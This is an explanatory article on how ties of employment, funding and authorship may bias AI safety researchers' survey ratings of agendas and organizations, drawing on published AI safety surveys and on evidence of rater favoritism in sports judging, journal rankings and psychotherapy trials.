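# Self-interest and own-agenda bias when AI safety researchers rate agendas and organizations

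## How AI safety surveys come to be answered by the people being rated

AI safety research is work on preventing harm from advanced AI systems. Researchers divide it into agendas, each with its own aim and methods. Examples include interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, and dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. Money and skilled people are scarce, so those who must choose between agendas or organizations often ask the field's researchers which look most promising. Many of the researchers who answer work on one of the agendas, or at one of the organizations, they are asked to rate.

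### Questions and users

These surveys typically ask for ratings on a scale. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers in each area to rate importance and tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress), then multiplied the average ratings to get a "promise" score. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts to rate the importance of a long list of security projects and seven others to rate how much effort each would take. They divided importance by effort, then by one plus the number of existing efforts, to estimate cost-effectiveness.

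Other organizers don't give respondents a fixed list. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts from 2023 and early 2024. Among other topics, they discussed which research direction would most reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). The experts mentioned interpretability most often, with six in favor and two against. Other surveys cover where more money should go or which organizations have helped most.

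Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes two surveys by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The funder's capacity-building team, which pays for programs that bring people into the field, asked a few hundred people in 2020 and again in 2023 what had shaped their careers, partly to evaluate its own grants. In 2023, 60% of respondents said one of their four main influences was a program or organization that the team was funding. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours came second on the list, with 66 mentions from 329 people.

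80,000 Hours, which the funder supports and respondents rated highly, cites the same survey as evidence that such programs work. The citation appears in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a page for people choosing careers, so the result reaches the next cohort. Donors rely on insiders' judgments too. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), a three-time recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund shares opinions of organizations to help readers decide where to give. A September 2025 comment on the forum post *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* agreed that AI safety has no counterpart to GiveWell, the charity evaluator, and referred people with more than $100,000 a year to give to the advisers at Longview Philanthropy. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects much more money soon from donors at Anthropic, the AI company.

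AI safety surveys question people with a stake in the answers mostly because people without one know too little. Having tried an interpretability method helps a great deal in judging whether it will hold up on a larger model, and the people who have tried it mostly work on interpretability. Older fields have the same problem. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an essay on research funding, observes that in specialized fields many of the best-qualified reviewers have collaborated with likely applicants. Strict conflict-of-interest rules can push panels toward reviewers from outside the subject, who then rely on prestige and polish. Surveys about who helped most also tend to miss a program's failures. For example, someone whom 80,000 Hours did not persuade to work on AI risk is much less likely to be among the respondents.

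### Ties, and what a high rating could bring

A tie is any link between a respondent and a rated item through employment, funding, authorship, a board seat or a close relationship. An own rating is a respondent's rating of an item they have a tie to. An untied rater of an item is a respondent with no recorded tie to it, though they usually have a tie to something else on the list.

Employees have an obvious interest in how their organization is rated, because they gain job security and standing if donors give more to organizations that rank near the top. Board members share the organization's reputation and feel responsible for its survival. Grant recipients have a narrower interest, because they need the funder to keep believing in the agenda at least until the grant is renewed. The interest of the person who wrote an agenda's founding paper lasts longer than an employee's or a grant recipient's.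 That person receives citations, students and invitations whenever the agenda gains favor, even after moving on to other work.

Sharing a funder with an organization can bias a respondent's rating of it in either direction. The respondent may want to rate it highly because its success makes the funder's whole portfolio look sound, or mark it down because it competes with their own organization for the same budget. Shared funding is easy to overlook and probably very common. 80,000 Hours describes Coefficient Giving as the largest funder of AI safety work, so the same funder may pay the salaries of respondents from organizations with no formal connection.

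People who own shares in a company can gain commercially from ratings that favor its services. Two senior people on the paper by Gekker and colleagues co-founded and hold shares in Irregular, a company that sells security testing and assessment to AI developers and governments. The disclosure statement acknowledges that several recommendations, including specifications for top-tier security testing and protocols for auditing AI companies, could expand the market for Irregular's services. In the expert scores, the testing specifications ranked second for cost-effectiveness and the auditing protocols ranked seventh for importance. These ranks do not show that shareholders produced them. The 14 workshop raters were a separate group as far as the paper describes them, but seven came from industry, and the paper does not list the raters' holdings.

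Few people enjoy giving a friend's life work a low rating, even when they have no money at stake. A respondent with friends at an organization also hears its own account of events. Former staff are the hardest to classify, because they may still hold shares, have friends there and want their former employer to be well regarded, or they may have left angry.

### One researcher, two numbers

Ines, a hypothetical interpretability researcher, rates interpretability 9 and dangerous-capability evaluations 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. Five quite different histories could explain her ratings.

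A researcher may rate her own agenda highly because she already believed in it when she joined. If she thought interpretability deserved a 9 and evaluations a 6 before anyone paid her, and chose her job accordingly, self-interest played no part in her ratings. Selection can still bias the staff's ratings as a group. If interpretability truly deserves a 7, and half of newcomers honestly guess 5 while the other half guess 9, those who guess 9 will apply for the jobs and those who guess 5 will go elsewhere. The staff will then rate interpretability two points too high, even though they are all honest. McLean noted a similar selection effect across the field, since everyone interviewed already accepted, at least to some degree, that AI poses an existential risk.

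Ines may instead know more than outsiders do. She may have seen unpublished results and watched colleagues fix problems that outsiders still count against the agenda. In that case, her 9 is accurate, and her 6 for evaluations may be too low because she is an outsider there. This explanation deserves to be taken seriously because Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

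Inside knowledge of an agenda can also lower a researcher's rating of it, because insiders see the failed experiments. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) cites a study by Gallo and colleagues of 1,044 reviewers of funding applications, in which those who considered themselves more expert graded more harshly. The paper's own, much smaller sample showed at most a hint of this. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), a review, cites two more studies in which reviewers were stricter on topics near their own. Those reviewers were grading other people's work, so rivalry may account for some of the harshness. If outsiders guess without bias, inside knowledge should raise ratings of some agendas and lower ratings of others. If insiders rated nearly every agenda higher than outsiders did, that would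 be hard to explain by knowledge alone, unless the researchers who learned their agenda was doing badly had already left it.

Motivated reasoning, or reasoning toward the conclusion that suits oneself, also leads to the same answers. Suppose both agendas deserve a 7. Ines accepts an encouraging interpretability result at once but searches an encouraging evaluations result for flaws. After a few years of this, she sincerely believes interpretability deserves a 9 and evaluations a 6. A commenter under the forum post *Selling out to AI companies is bad* hypothesized that people systematically underestimate how far money, power and prestige will sway their beliefs. If they are right, there is little point in asking Ines whether her job affects her judgment.

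A researcher might privately rate her own agenda 8 and a competing one 7, but report 9 and 6 because she expects funders to read the averages. If four people rate each agenda, her changes raise one average by a quarter of a point and lower the other by the same amount, which can be enough to reverse the order of two closely ranked agendas. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment by Balietti and colleagues on peer evaluation of creative work, in which stronger competition made reviews more self-serving and disagreement more frequent. Respondents probably have more reason to adjust their ratings this way when a survey influences funding, although the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in AI safety.

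Familiarity can bias a rater who has no stake in the result. Ines knows the vocabulary, evidence standards and people of interpretability, so a paper in that style seems rigorous to her and an evaluations paper seems loose. Teplitskiy and colleagues found a similar pattern in reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, which tells reviewers to judge only scientific validity. Reviewers favored authors close to them in the co-authorship network. Even co-authors of an author's co-authors scored manuscripts higher than more distant reviewers did, though neither group had much to gain. The researchers attribute this to scientists clustering in schools of thought and approving of work that shares their assumptions.

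AI safety has clusters as well. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites an analysis by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers working on avoiding an AI takeover and researchers working on socially judicious AI mostly cite their own group. This insularity does not show that members overrate their own side.

### The gap and the bias

The three-point difference between Ines's 9 and her 6 is weak evidence of bias, because interpretability may be the better agenda. It is more useful to compare her 9 with other people's ratings of interpretability. The own-rating gap is how much higher respondents with ties to an item rate it than respondents without ties do, after adjusting for how generous each respondent is in general. If Ines is typical of interpretability researchers, and raters without ties who are equally generous on everything else give interpretability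 a 7, the gap is two points.

Own-side bias is the part of the gap between insiders' and untied raters' scores that comes from the insiders' error rather than their better knowledge of the item. Suppose insiders give interpretability a 9 and untied raters give it a 7. If it deserves a 7, the full two points are bias. If it deserves a 9, there is no bias and the untied raters are wrong. If it deserves an 8, each group is off by one point and half the gap is bias. Survey data can't distinguish these cases because nobody observes the true value. Teplitskiy and colleagues likewise said they could not tell whether close reviewers overrated manuscripts or distant ones underrated them.

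Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that works on building compassion for all sentient beings into AI, asked people to rate, from −5 to +5, their agreement that work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more at the margin than work on existential risks. Its report, *What is the alignment community thinking*, gives an average of +1.2 for a panel of 14 researchers, most of them focused on s-risks, and −1.2 for voters from the wider community. A commenter, Howie Lempel, objected that about five of the 14 seemed to be mainly animal-welfare or digital-sentience researchers, far above their share of the field. CaML accepted the point but replied that it helps to have people who have thought deeply about the subject. The difference between the two averages could reflect either how the panel was selected or what its members know, and the poll can't show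 which matters more. The gap also isn't a clean measure of how much people favor their own work, because CaML did not separate voters by their ties to s-risk work, the panel itself was widely split, and the community vote took place on a single forum whose readers have leanings of their own.

### Former staff, outsiders and anonymous answers

The five explanations do part company once the organizer looks beyond current staff. The table sets out what each predicts if it acts alone.

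| Why Ines rates her agenda highly | Is it an error? | Former staff | Outsiders | Anonymous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She joined because she believed in it | Only as far as her first guess was wrong | Stay high, unless they left because they lost faith | High among believers who never got a job there | No change |
| She knows more | No | Stay high while their knowledge is current | Rise once they see the same results | No change |
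| She reasons toward what suits her | Yes, in the belief | Fall as salary and standing stop depending on it | No inflation, though rivals mark it down | Little change, since she is sincere |
| She rates strategically | Yes, in the answer; the belief may be sound | Honest, unless shares or other stakes remain | Competitors for the same money mark it down | Change, in either direction |
| She favors what is familiar | Yes, where comfort stands in for evidence | Stay high for years | High among people with the same training | No change |

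Lower ratings from former staff than from current staff could reflect current staff's self-interest, but they could also arise because people who lose faith in an agenda are more likely to leave. People who left for an unrelated reason, such as the end of a fixed contract, make a fairer comparison. There is little evidence from other fields on whether favoritism fades after a tie ends. Jang and colleagues, cited by Teplitskiy and colleagues, found that Korean grant reviewers were slightly more generous to applicants with whom they shared, or had once shared, an institution. Because that finding covers current and past ties together, it leaves the question open.

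Outsiders' ratings are useful if the organizer knows how each outsider is connected to the agenda being rated. An academic who trained in interpretability and now works on something else has no current stake in it but still shares the field's tastes. A high rating of interpretability from that person is evidence that self-interest alone doesn't explain such ratings, though familiarity still might. A low rating from an evaluations researcher may reflect competition for the same grants.

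Anonymity mainly affects strategic rating, and the direction depends on who Ines thinks will read her answers. If the public can see names, rating her own agenda or organization suspiciously high makes her somewhat less credible, so anonymity raises these ratings. If her employer can see names, anonymity frees her to write the 8 she believes, which lowers them. If an organizer finds no difference between named and anonymous answers, the two effects may be cancelling out.

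## What published surveys show about ratings of one's own side

AI safety surveys probably contain hundreds of ratings that respondents gave to their own agendas or organizations, but organizers have hardly ever separated these from the other ratings. None of the main surveys published between 2018 and 2026 reports the gap between the two. A few compare respondents by employer or by cause, which is the closest the field has to direct evidence, and their results are mixed.

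### Specialists rating their own specialties

The 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, led from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, relies heavily on researchers' ratings of their own fields. The team divided technical safety and security research into 105 areas and chose example papers for each. They invited each paper's first author, along with some co-authors and other specialists. Of the 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one area, and they rated about five each on average. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise from a list of 20, then saw only the areas in those categories. An interpretability researcher would probably have rated mostly interpretability areas.

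The survey was anonymous, so nobody can tell how many ratings were of the respondent's own research area. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't check whether experts favored their own areas. They had hoped that asking everyone to answer only within their expertise would at least make any bias more uniform.

If the bias is uniform, the ratings can still be used to rank areas. Suppose specialists in every area rate their own area half a point too high for both importance and tractability. The order stays roughly the same, so a funder who only wants to know which area comes first is little affected, but one who wants to know whether any area deserves $10 million is worse off because they all look better than they are.

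Uneven inflation would distort the ranking more than even inflation. Researchers who depend on a single nervous funder may exaggerate more than researchers with permanent jobs, and a fashionable area may attract ratings from people who only dabble in it. Even a small amount of uneven inflation could change the survey's ranking. An area that deserves a 4 on both scales has a promise score of 16, and half a point of inflation on each scale raises it to 20.25. That gain equals the gap between first place (21.25) and fifteenth (17). Several of the top scores also come from only three or four raters.

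Even with names on the answers, the bias could not have been measured in an area rated only by its own specialists, because there would be no ratings from people without ties to the area for comparison.

The results suggest that specialists didn't praise everything they work on. Several areas of machine learning theory, such as the study of why very large networks avoid overfitting, ranked near the bottom. If the people who rated those areas also worked on them, they didn't think their own work would do much to prevent severe harm, perhaps because they had never thought of it as safety research. Security specialists gave access control 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. That low score seems to go against their own interest, because it means admitting that $10 million would achieve little. However, O'Brien and colleagues concluded that such areas need programs costing more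 than $10 million, so a low tractability score wouldn't necessarily reduce a specialist's funding.

Of the 31 respondents who favored work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for talented people. These five are well placed to know, but they may also be the people the funding would pay.

O'Brien and colleagues describe it as a strong signal for funders that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. This threshold is easy to reach. If a respondent rates five areas, and each has an independent 50% chance of scoring 4 or higher on both, the chance that at least one does is 97%, which would produce about 51 such respondents out of 53. The calculation is rough, since some people rated many more areas than others, but it shows that respondents needn't have been very optimistic about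 the typical area.

Either sound judgment or bias would produce this result. Researchers mostly choose areas they consider important and tractable, and people whose salaries depend on an area will rarely conclude that nothing in it deserves money. Ratings of the same areas by people who work on something else would help separate the two explanations, but this survey was designed to collect as few of those ratings as possible.

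### The 2026 summit survey

A February 2026 survey appears to show the opposite of favoritism. It polled attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, the Centre for Effective Altruism's small gathering for leaders in work on existential risk. The organizers published answers from the 59 attendees who agreed to share them. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 subfields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations ranked highest.

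Attendees also rated whether the community should work more or less on various risks, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The risk that people will use AI to seize power averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. The risk that misaligned AI systems will seize power themselves, which much technical research aims to prevent, averaged −0.14.

The published results don't give attendees' occupations, so it is unclear whether these answers are striking concessions by technical researchers or mostly other people's views. About nine of the 58 people who answered the subfield question chose technical research. If 12 of the 58 were technical researchers and they cast all nine votes, three quarters of them backed their own field. If 40 were technical researchers, fewer than a quarter did. The 15% figure is therefore compatible with strong favoritism and with almost none. Policy and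 advocacy may also have come first partly because many policy people and advocates attended.

Even a breakdown by occupation would need careful reading, because the question was about additional resources. A researcher can consider technical work the most important work in the field and still think it already gets a large enough share of the money.

Commenters disagreed about how much the organizers had shaped the answers. One objected that the organizers had mostly invited people from one intellectual cluster centered on effective altruism and two office hubs, Constellation and Trajan House. Prominent members of that cluster had written widely read memos urging more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the organizers had prioritized those memos on the reading list. The commenter compared the process to an echo chamber and guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking on AI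 safety and existential risk.

An organizer agreed that the event selects for people who focus on existential risk, that some talks and popular memos had stressed human takeover, and that some attendees had answered the survey after reading those memos. But the organizer said that the team highlighted particular memos only at the beginning, that attendees' votes soon determined the order, and that some of the highlighted memos did worse than others that argued for more attention to risks from aligned AI. The organizer thought many people had probably answered before opening the memos, but didn't have full data.

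The votes on memos are weak evidence that the memos persuaded attendees, because the organizers may have invited people who already agreed. Knowing when each person answered would be more useful, because the organizers could compare early answers with late ones. Attendees also wrote the memos, so someone who had just argued for a topic in writing could then vote to give it more resources.

Another commenter named five schools of thought outside the main cluster, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI development. An attendee replied that about half of the five were decently represented. If nearly everyone invited has the same outlook, raters with recorded ties to an agenda or organization will like the same things as raters without them. Comparing their ratings will then show little own-side bias, even when the whole group is wrong.

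### When staff put another cause first

The most direct comparison of people with different loyalties covers whole causes rather than AI safety agendas. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports a survey of 37 leaders at effective altruism organizations. One question asked them to compare the value of donations to four funds, which supported the long-term future, the effective altruism community, animal welfare, and global health and development.

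Of those who answered, 18 considered the Long-Term Future fund the most cost-effective. Only 10 of the 37 leaders worked on the long-term future, so at least eight of those 18 worked on something else. They weren't necessarily neutral, because many worked at organizations that researched how to set priorities or tried to grow the movement, and such organizations often share funders and ideas with long-term-future groups.

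80,000 Hours thought its choice of organizations might explain the result, so it contacted another 20 people who worked on global poverty or animal welfare and had identified as effective altruists before taking their current jobs. It reasoned that if they preferred their own causes, this would only confirm that people disagree, but if they said long-term work was at least as good, that would be real evidence. Thirteen replied. The table gives the median value each group put on a donation to each fund, with the community fund set at 100.

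| Fund | Movement leaders (27) | Animal welfare and poverty staff (11 to 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism community | 100 | 100 |
| Long-term future | 167 | 100 |
| Animal welfare | 10 | 133 |
| Global health and development | 5 | 33 |

About half of the additional staff ranked their own cause's fund first, and the rest chose the community or long-term fund. The leaders were more one-sided. Among those working on the long-term future or movement building, 80,000 Hours found nobody who rated direct work on poverty or animals as equally cost-effective.

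Ratings from staff who place another cause above their own deserve more weight than ratings from staff who favor their own, since the first group has little to gain by it. Their ratings are some evidence that people's opinions don't always depend on their jobs. But the sample is tiny, and these staff belonged to a movement whose leaders already favored the long-term future. Some may have deferred to those leaders or wanted to sound sophisticated. The more one-sided group may also have been right about which cause was best.

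The animal welfare figures can't be used to measure how much more highly people rate their own cause than outsiders do. The median of 133 combines the answers of animal welfare staff with those of poverty staff, who were outsiders to animal welfare. The scale may also distort the ratings. Comparing every fund with the community fund removes differences in how generously people rate overall, but seven of the leaders worked on building the movement. If they overrated the community fund, they made the other three funds look worse.

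80,000 Hours also tried giving each organization one vote, split among its respondents, and the conclusions barely changed. This stops an organization with several respondents from dominating, but it doesn't correct for how many organizations each cause contributes, which was the main worry. A commenter on an earlier round, *Survey of leaders in the EA community*, had classified the participating organizations by cause and argued that people shouldn't treat the result as a general survey of leaders' priorities. The commenter, who favored work on the far future, also wrote that the survey had made them more worried that groupthink explained their own view.

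The 2018 organizers discussed unflattering explanations for their results. Leaders might enjoy holding counterintuitive views, or might hire people who already agree with them. In a 2017 survey of 1,450 people in the wider movement, 41% chose poverty reduction as their top priority. People outside the leadership had less of a stake in long-term work but had also spent less time with the arguments for it, so leaders' self-interest or their better knowledge could explain the difference equally well.

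### Employees who credited their employer

Respondents' ratings of their own side visibly changed a published result in the 2020 survey by Open Phil, now Coefficient Giving. The funder invited 242 people whose careers it or its advisers considered especially valuable for the long-term future, and 217 responded. Many worked on AI risk or planned to. Respondents rated how far each of 34 organizations, writings and meeting places had helped or hindered their positive impact on the world. Each answer was worth between −10 and +10 points. The funder then weighted respondents by its best guess at the value of their careers, and calculated results with and without the weights.

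OpenAI ranked much higher with the weights applied. Open Phil explains that OpenAI's employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact. A company can therefore rise in such a ranking through its own employees' answers alone.

The employees may have been telling the truth. The question was about effects on the respondent's own life, and a job at OpenAI could well have had a larger effect than a book or a conference. Outsiders couldn't report that benefit, because they had never had the job. Staff would naturally give a high rating and everyone else a low one, even if nobody was biased.

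The weights may also have counted the same fact twice. If the advisers valued someone's career partly because the person worked at OpenAI, the job raised that person's weight, which then raised OpenAI's score. Open Phil keeps the individual weights private and published only the top ten items on each measure, so readers can't work out how much of OpenAI's score came from its staff.

Open Phil, which ran the survey, advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking. Respondents knew Open Phil was running the survey, their answers were not anonymous to it, and some may have been crediting it for grants to other items on the list. Open Phil ranked first or second when respondents saw its name on a list of influences, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences without a list. Politeness toward a funder could explain the difference, but so could memory, because other items moved as well.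 For example, local effective altruism groups ranked first or tied for first without the list, and fourth or seventh with it.

Leaders of several listed organizations, including 80,000 Hours and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also gave feedback on the survey's design before anyone answered it. Some of the advisers who recommended respondents worked at listed organizations, which Open Phil flagged as a possible source of bias. An adviser will tend to recommend people they know, and many of those people will know the adviser's organization. Open Phil took more care with its own ties when it set respondents' weights. It gave the same weight to six respondents who worked at or closely with it, so that it wouldn't have to rank them.

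### MIRI staff and AI company staff

One employer's staff can differ from everyone else for reasons that have little to do with money. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 responses. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

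Five of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. They gave average probabilities of 70% and 80% on the two questions, compared with about 19% and 28% among people at other organizations. Nobody was rating MIRI, but the first question comes close to asking MIRI staff to rate their own organization, because a high answer implies that the world badly needs more technical safety research, which is MIRI's work.

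Self-interest is a poor explanation for a difference of more than 50 points. Technical safety researchers at the other organizations also benefit when people think their work is urgent, and they gave much lower answers. More likely, MIRI attracted people who already expected a catastrophe, or its staff persuaded one another, though neither would show who was right.

Among respondents who named an employer, the five from MIRI raised the mean answer to the second question from about 28% to about 37%. The median was less sensitive, at 30% for the whole survey and 26% for people who named an employer other than MIRI. Another 17 respondents didn't name an employer, so the comparison could be off if some of them also worked at MIRI. Bensinger checked whether MIRI's staff had been unusually keen to respond and found only a small sign of it. MIRI's staff were about 15% of the people invited and 19%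 of those who named an employer.

Bensinger also misjudged the rest of the field, predicting in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organizations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim similar to the first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. Bensinger attributed at least part of the error to changes in the field since 2017. Working among people who share a view may also make it seem more common than it is.

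In one survey, staff at AI companies supported safety practices for such companies more strongly than academics or nonprofit staff did, which a simple account of self-interest wouldn't predict. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, asked experts about 50 practices, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. The practices were for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 responded, rating their agreement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Company staff averaged 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people at nonprofits and think tanks and 1.16 for academics.

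The companies' own staff were the most enthusiastic, which is surprising because many of the practices would cost the companies money or limit their freedom. But the respondents were not typical employees. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues) lists the 33 people who agreed to be named. Eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, and several were safety researchers, whose skills would be in greater demand if companies adopted more of the practices. The organizers had also taken some of the practices from what companies were already doing, so agreeing with them partly meant approving an employer's existing policy. GovAI also had a tie to the respondents, since one of those named worked there.

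The higher average among company staff doesn't show that they favored their own side either. Schuett and colleagues found no significant difference between sectors on any single practice. Company staff may just have been more generous raters who scored nearly everything slightly higher.

The statistical test probably makes the overall difference look more certain than it is. The comparison between company staff and academics produced a test statistic of 325,295. With 51 people, it could not have exceeded a few thousand if each person had counted once, so the test must have treated every rating as a separate observation, with up to 50 coming from a single enthusiastic employee. A test that grouped each person's answers would be more informative, but only Schuett and colleagues can run it, because they withheld respondents' sectors to protect anonymity. For the same reason, nobody else can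 check whether company staff were especially favorable to practices their employers had already adopted.

### Public data, and organizers with agendas

AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research program, released more data than any of these organizers. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In early 2024 the company surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on how promising they found various research directions. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they rated evaluations and interpretability highest and theoretical work lowest. The *alignment survey dashboard*, a public code repository, contains the anonymized data.

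The write-up doesn't compare researchers' ratings of their own direction with their ratings of others. It does compare answers by gender and relate support for theoretical work to how patient respondents are about money, but it doesn't report whether people who do theoretical work rated it more highly. Respondents could name their employer, and they named about two dozen organizations. To estimate how respondents rated their own agendas, an analyst would have to guess those agendas from their employers. That might work for a small group with one agenda, but staff at OpenAI or Anthropic could be working on almost any agenda.

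One decision in the survey involved real money. Each eligible respondent picked a safety organization from a list, and AE Studio donated $40 to it. AI Safety Camp, a program for people entering the field, received 37 of the 93 choices, more than any other organization. Seven participants had said they were involved with it. Even if all seven chose the camp, the other 30 choices came from people with no recorded tie to it.

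Some of those 30 may have had a tie that the survey missed. One respondent wrote that they had heard about the survey on the camp's Slack channel while the camp's funding was in doubt, and that the $40 had been a strong reason to take part. They weren't sure they had done enough research to count as an alignment researcher. AE Studio's invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, was open to anyone associated with alignment, so any organization could have improved its result by sending the link to its supporters. AE Studio replied that the camp had publicly asked for money, which could also explain its popularity.

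An organizer's own agenda can affect how it interprets a survey's results. AE Studio favors neglected approaches and acknowledged that most of them would count as theoretical work, which was unpopular with respondents. It warned readers against concluding that theory should be abandoned. It suspected that researchers preferred evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. It also argued that the survey strengthened the case for neglected approaches, because most respondents doubted that current research was on track. All of this may be correct, and the company was open about its interest, but an organizer whose own agenda had ranked first would have had less reason to look for flaws in the ranking.

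Later surveys also don't separate respondents with a tie to an item from those without one. This applies to both the poll results that CaML published and the 2026 survey by Gekker and colleagues. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, CaML's July 2026 invitation to the polls that included the s-risk question, names four panelists, including Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering. The center works on s-risks, so at least one panelist was rating his own agenda. Another poll asked whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, which is CaML's own subject.

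## How large the bias is in other fields where it has been measured

AI safety surveys rarely record raters' ties to what they rate, but researchers who study sport, academic publishing and grant funding have often been able to look up such ties. In each field, they have found that raters favor their own side. The size of the effect varies considerably, as does the share of it that turns out to be error.

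### Football coaches and ski-jumping judges

College football coaches in the United States vote in a national poll of the best teams, and they may vote for their own. For years the poll helped decide which teams played in the most lucrative postseason games, so a coach's ballot could bring his university money. *Conflicts of interest distort public evaluations* (Kotchen and Potoski, 2014) found that coaches favored their own team more when they stood to gain more from it, and that they also favored other teams whose success would earn their own university money.

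Kotchen and Potoski found that direct financial incentives explained only part of the bias. Even after allowing for those incentives, they found that coaches ranked their own team and others in its conference (its league) more favorably. Coaches also favored teams they had beaten, which made their own record look better.

That last habit would be hard to spot in an AI safety survey. An interpretability researcher whose method has outperformed a rival technique has a reason to call that technique impressive. A survey organizer who recorded only employers and grants would count her as an untied rater of the rival agenda. Her generous rating would raise the untied average and make the own-rating gap for that agenda look smaller than it is.

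Most AI safety respondents have less money at stake in a single rating than a coach did, which should make them less biased. But a team that a coach overrates may lose in public the following Saturday, while nobody may ever learn whether interpretability deserved a 9, and this lack of feedback could make respondents more biased. The smaller stakes probably matter more for the typical respondent, though the stakes may be no smaller for someone whose grant renewal depends on the survey.

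Bias is easier to isolate in sports judging, because a whole panel watches the same performance. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that judges gave athletes from their own countries higher scores than other judges gave the same athletes. An Austrian judge has no inside knowledge of how well an Austrian skier has just landed, so nearly all of this gap must be bias. A review by Braeunig (2025) cites evidence of the same favoritism in dressage and gymnastics.

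Ski jumping judges mark style out of 20, and an article in Science Norway reports that judges from one country gave compatriots about 0.22 extra points. That is tiny on a 20-point scale, but judges rarely disagree by much. The standard deviation of their marks for a single jump is about 0.3 points, so the favoritism equals roughly 70% of the usual disagreement. It was stronger among judges from countries that do badly on an international index of perceived corruption, and the article contrasts them with Norwegian and Finnish judges, so 0.22 may be well above the average for all countries.

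Zitzewitz also found that judges appeared to adjust their favoritism to the stakes, to how closely people were watching the event, and to how subjective the judged element was. The last two suggest a larger bias in AI safety surveys, because the promise of a research agenda is far more subjective than the style of a landing, and an anonymous respondent faces none of the scrutiny a judge faces in front of a crowd.

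In ski jumping, other judges compensated for a colleague's favoritism, and biased judges were less likely to be selected for the Olympics. In figure skating, judges seemed to trade votes and score in blocs, and biased judges were more likely to be selected.

Because of these reactions, the gap between a biased judge and the other judges can be smaller when the panel's average is further off. Suppose one of five judges adds 0.2 points for a compatriot. If the other four each take off 0.05 points to compensate, the panel's average is correct, but the gap between the biased judge and the average of the others grows to 0.25 points. If two of the four instead add 0.2 points as part of a deal and the other two don't adjust their scores, the panel's average is 0.12 points too high, but the gap shrinks to 0.1.

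Survey respondents can't see one another's answers, so a vote-trading deal like those among skating judges would be hard to enforce. But respondents who share a funder or a general outlook may favor one another's agendas without a deal. Respondents may also try to offset bias they expect from others. For example, someone who expects evaluations researchers to inflate the ratings of their own agenda may rate that agenda lower. An own-rating gap can therefore overstate or understate how far the average rating is off.

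### Journals and therapies

Surveys that ask academics to rate journals are closer in form to AI safety surveys. *A critical evaluation of expert survey-based journal rankings* (Serenko and Bontis, 2018) used data from two such surveys, one of journals on knowledge management and intellectual capital and one of journals on eHealth. Raters gave higher scores to journals that specialized in their own research interests.

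However, Serenko and Bontis found that the favoritism varied by research topic. If it differs between subfields of knowledge management, it could easily differ between interpretability and security research, so O'Brien and colleagues' hope for a uniform bias looks optimistic.

Serenko and Bontis surveyed 233 researchers in knowledge management and intellectual capital. Respondents rated a journal higher if they had published in it, reviewed for it or edited it. Their ratings of a journal's contribution also rose steeply with how well they knew it.

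People may submit to a journal because they already think well of it, so these differences may partly reflect selection, just as people may join an agenda because they already believe in it. The link with familiarity also means that raters with no ties to a small agenda may rate it too low if they have barely heard of it, which would make an accurate rating from its own staff look like favoritism.

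Nobody later learns which journal ranking was correct, and the same is true of research agendas, so the journal results are a reasonable guide to how AI safety researchers rate areas they have published in. The results probably understate how far employees favor their employer, because a journal's ranking affects only how a few lines on an author's CV look, which is a mild interest compared with a salary.

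In psychotherapy research, favoritism can affect the results of trials. Researchers call an investigator's belief in one of the therapies being compared "researcher allegiance." Lester Luborsky, and later Thomas Munder, compared investigators' allegiances with their trial results and found that the favored therapies tended to do better. This doesn't prove bias, since investigators may believe in a therapy because it worked in earlier trials. But an investigator can also unintentionally bias a trial, for example by training the therapists better in one method or by choosing a weak alternative for comparison.

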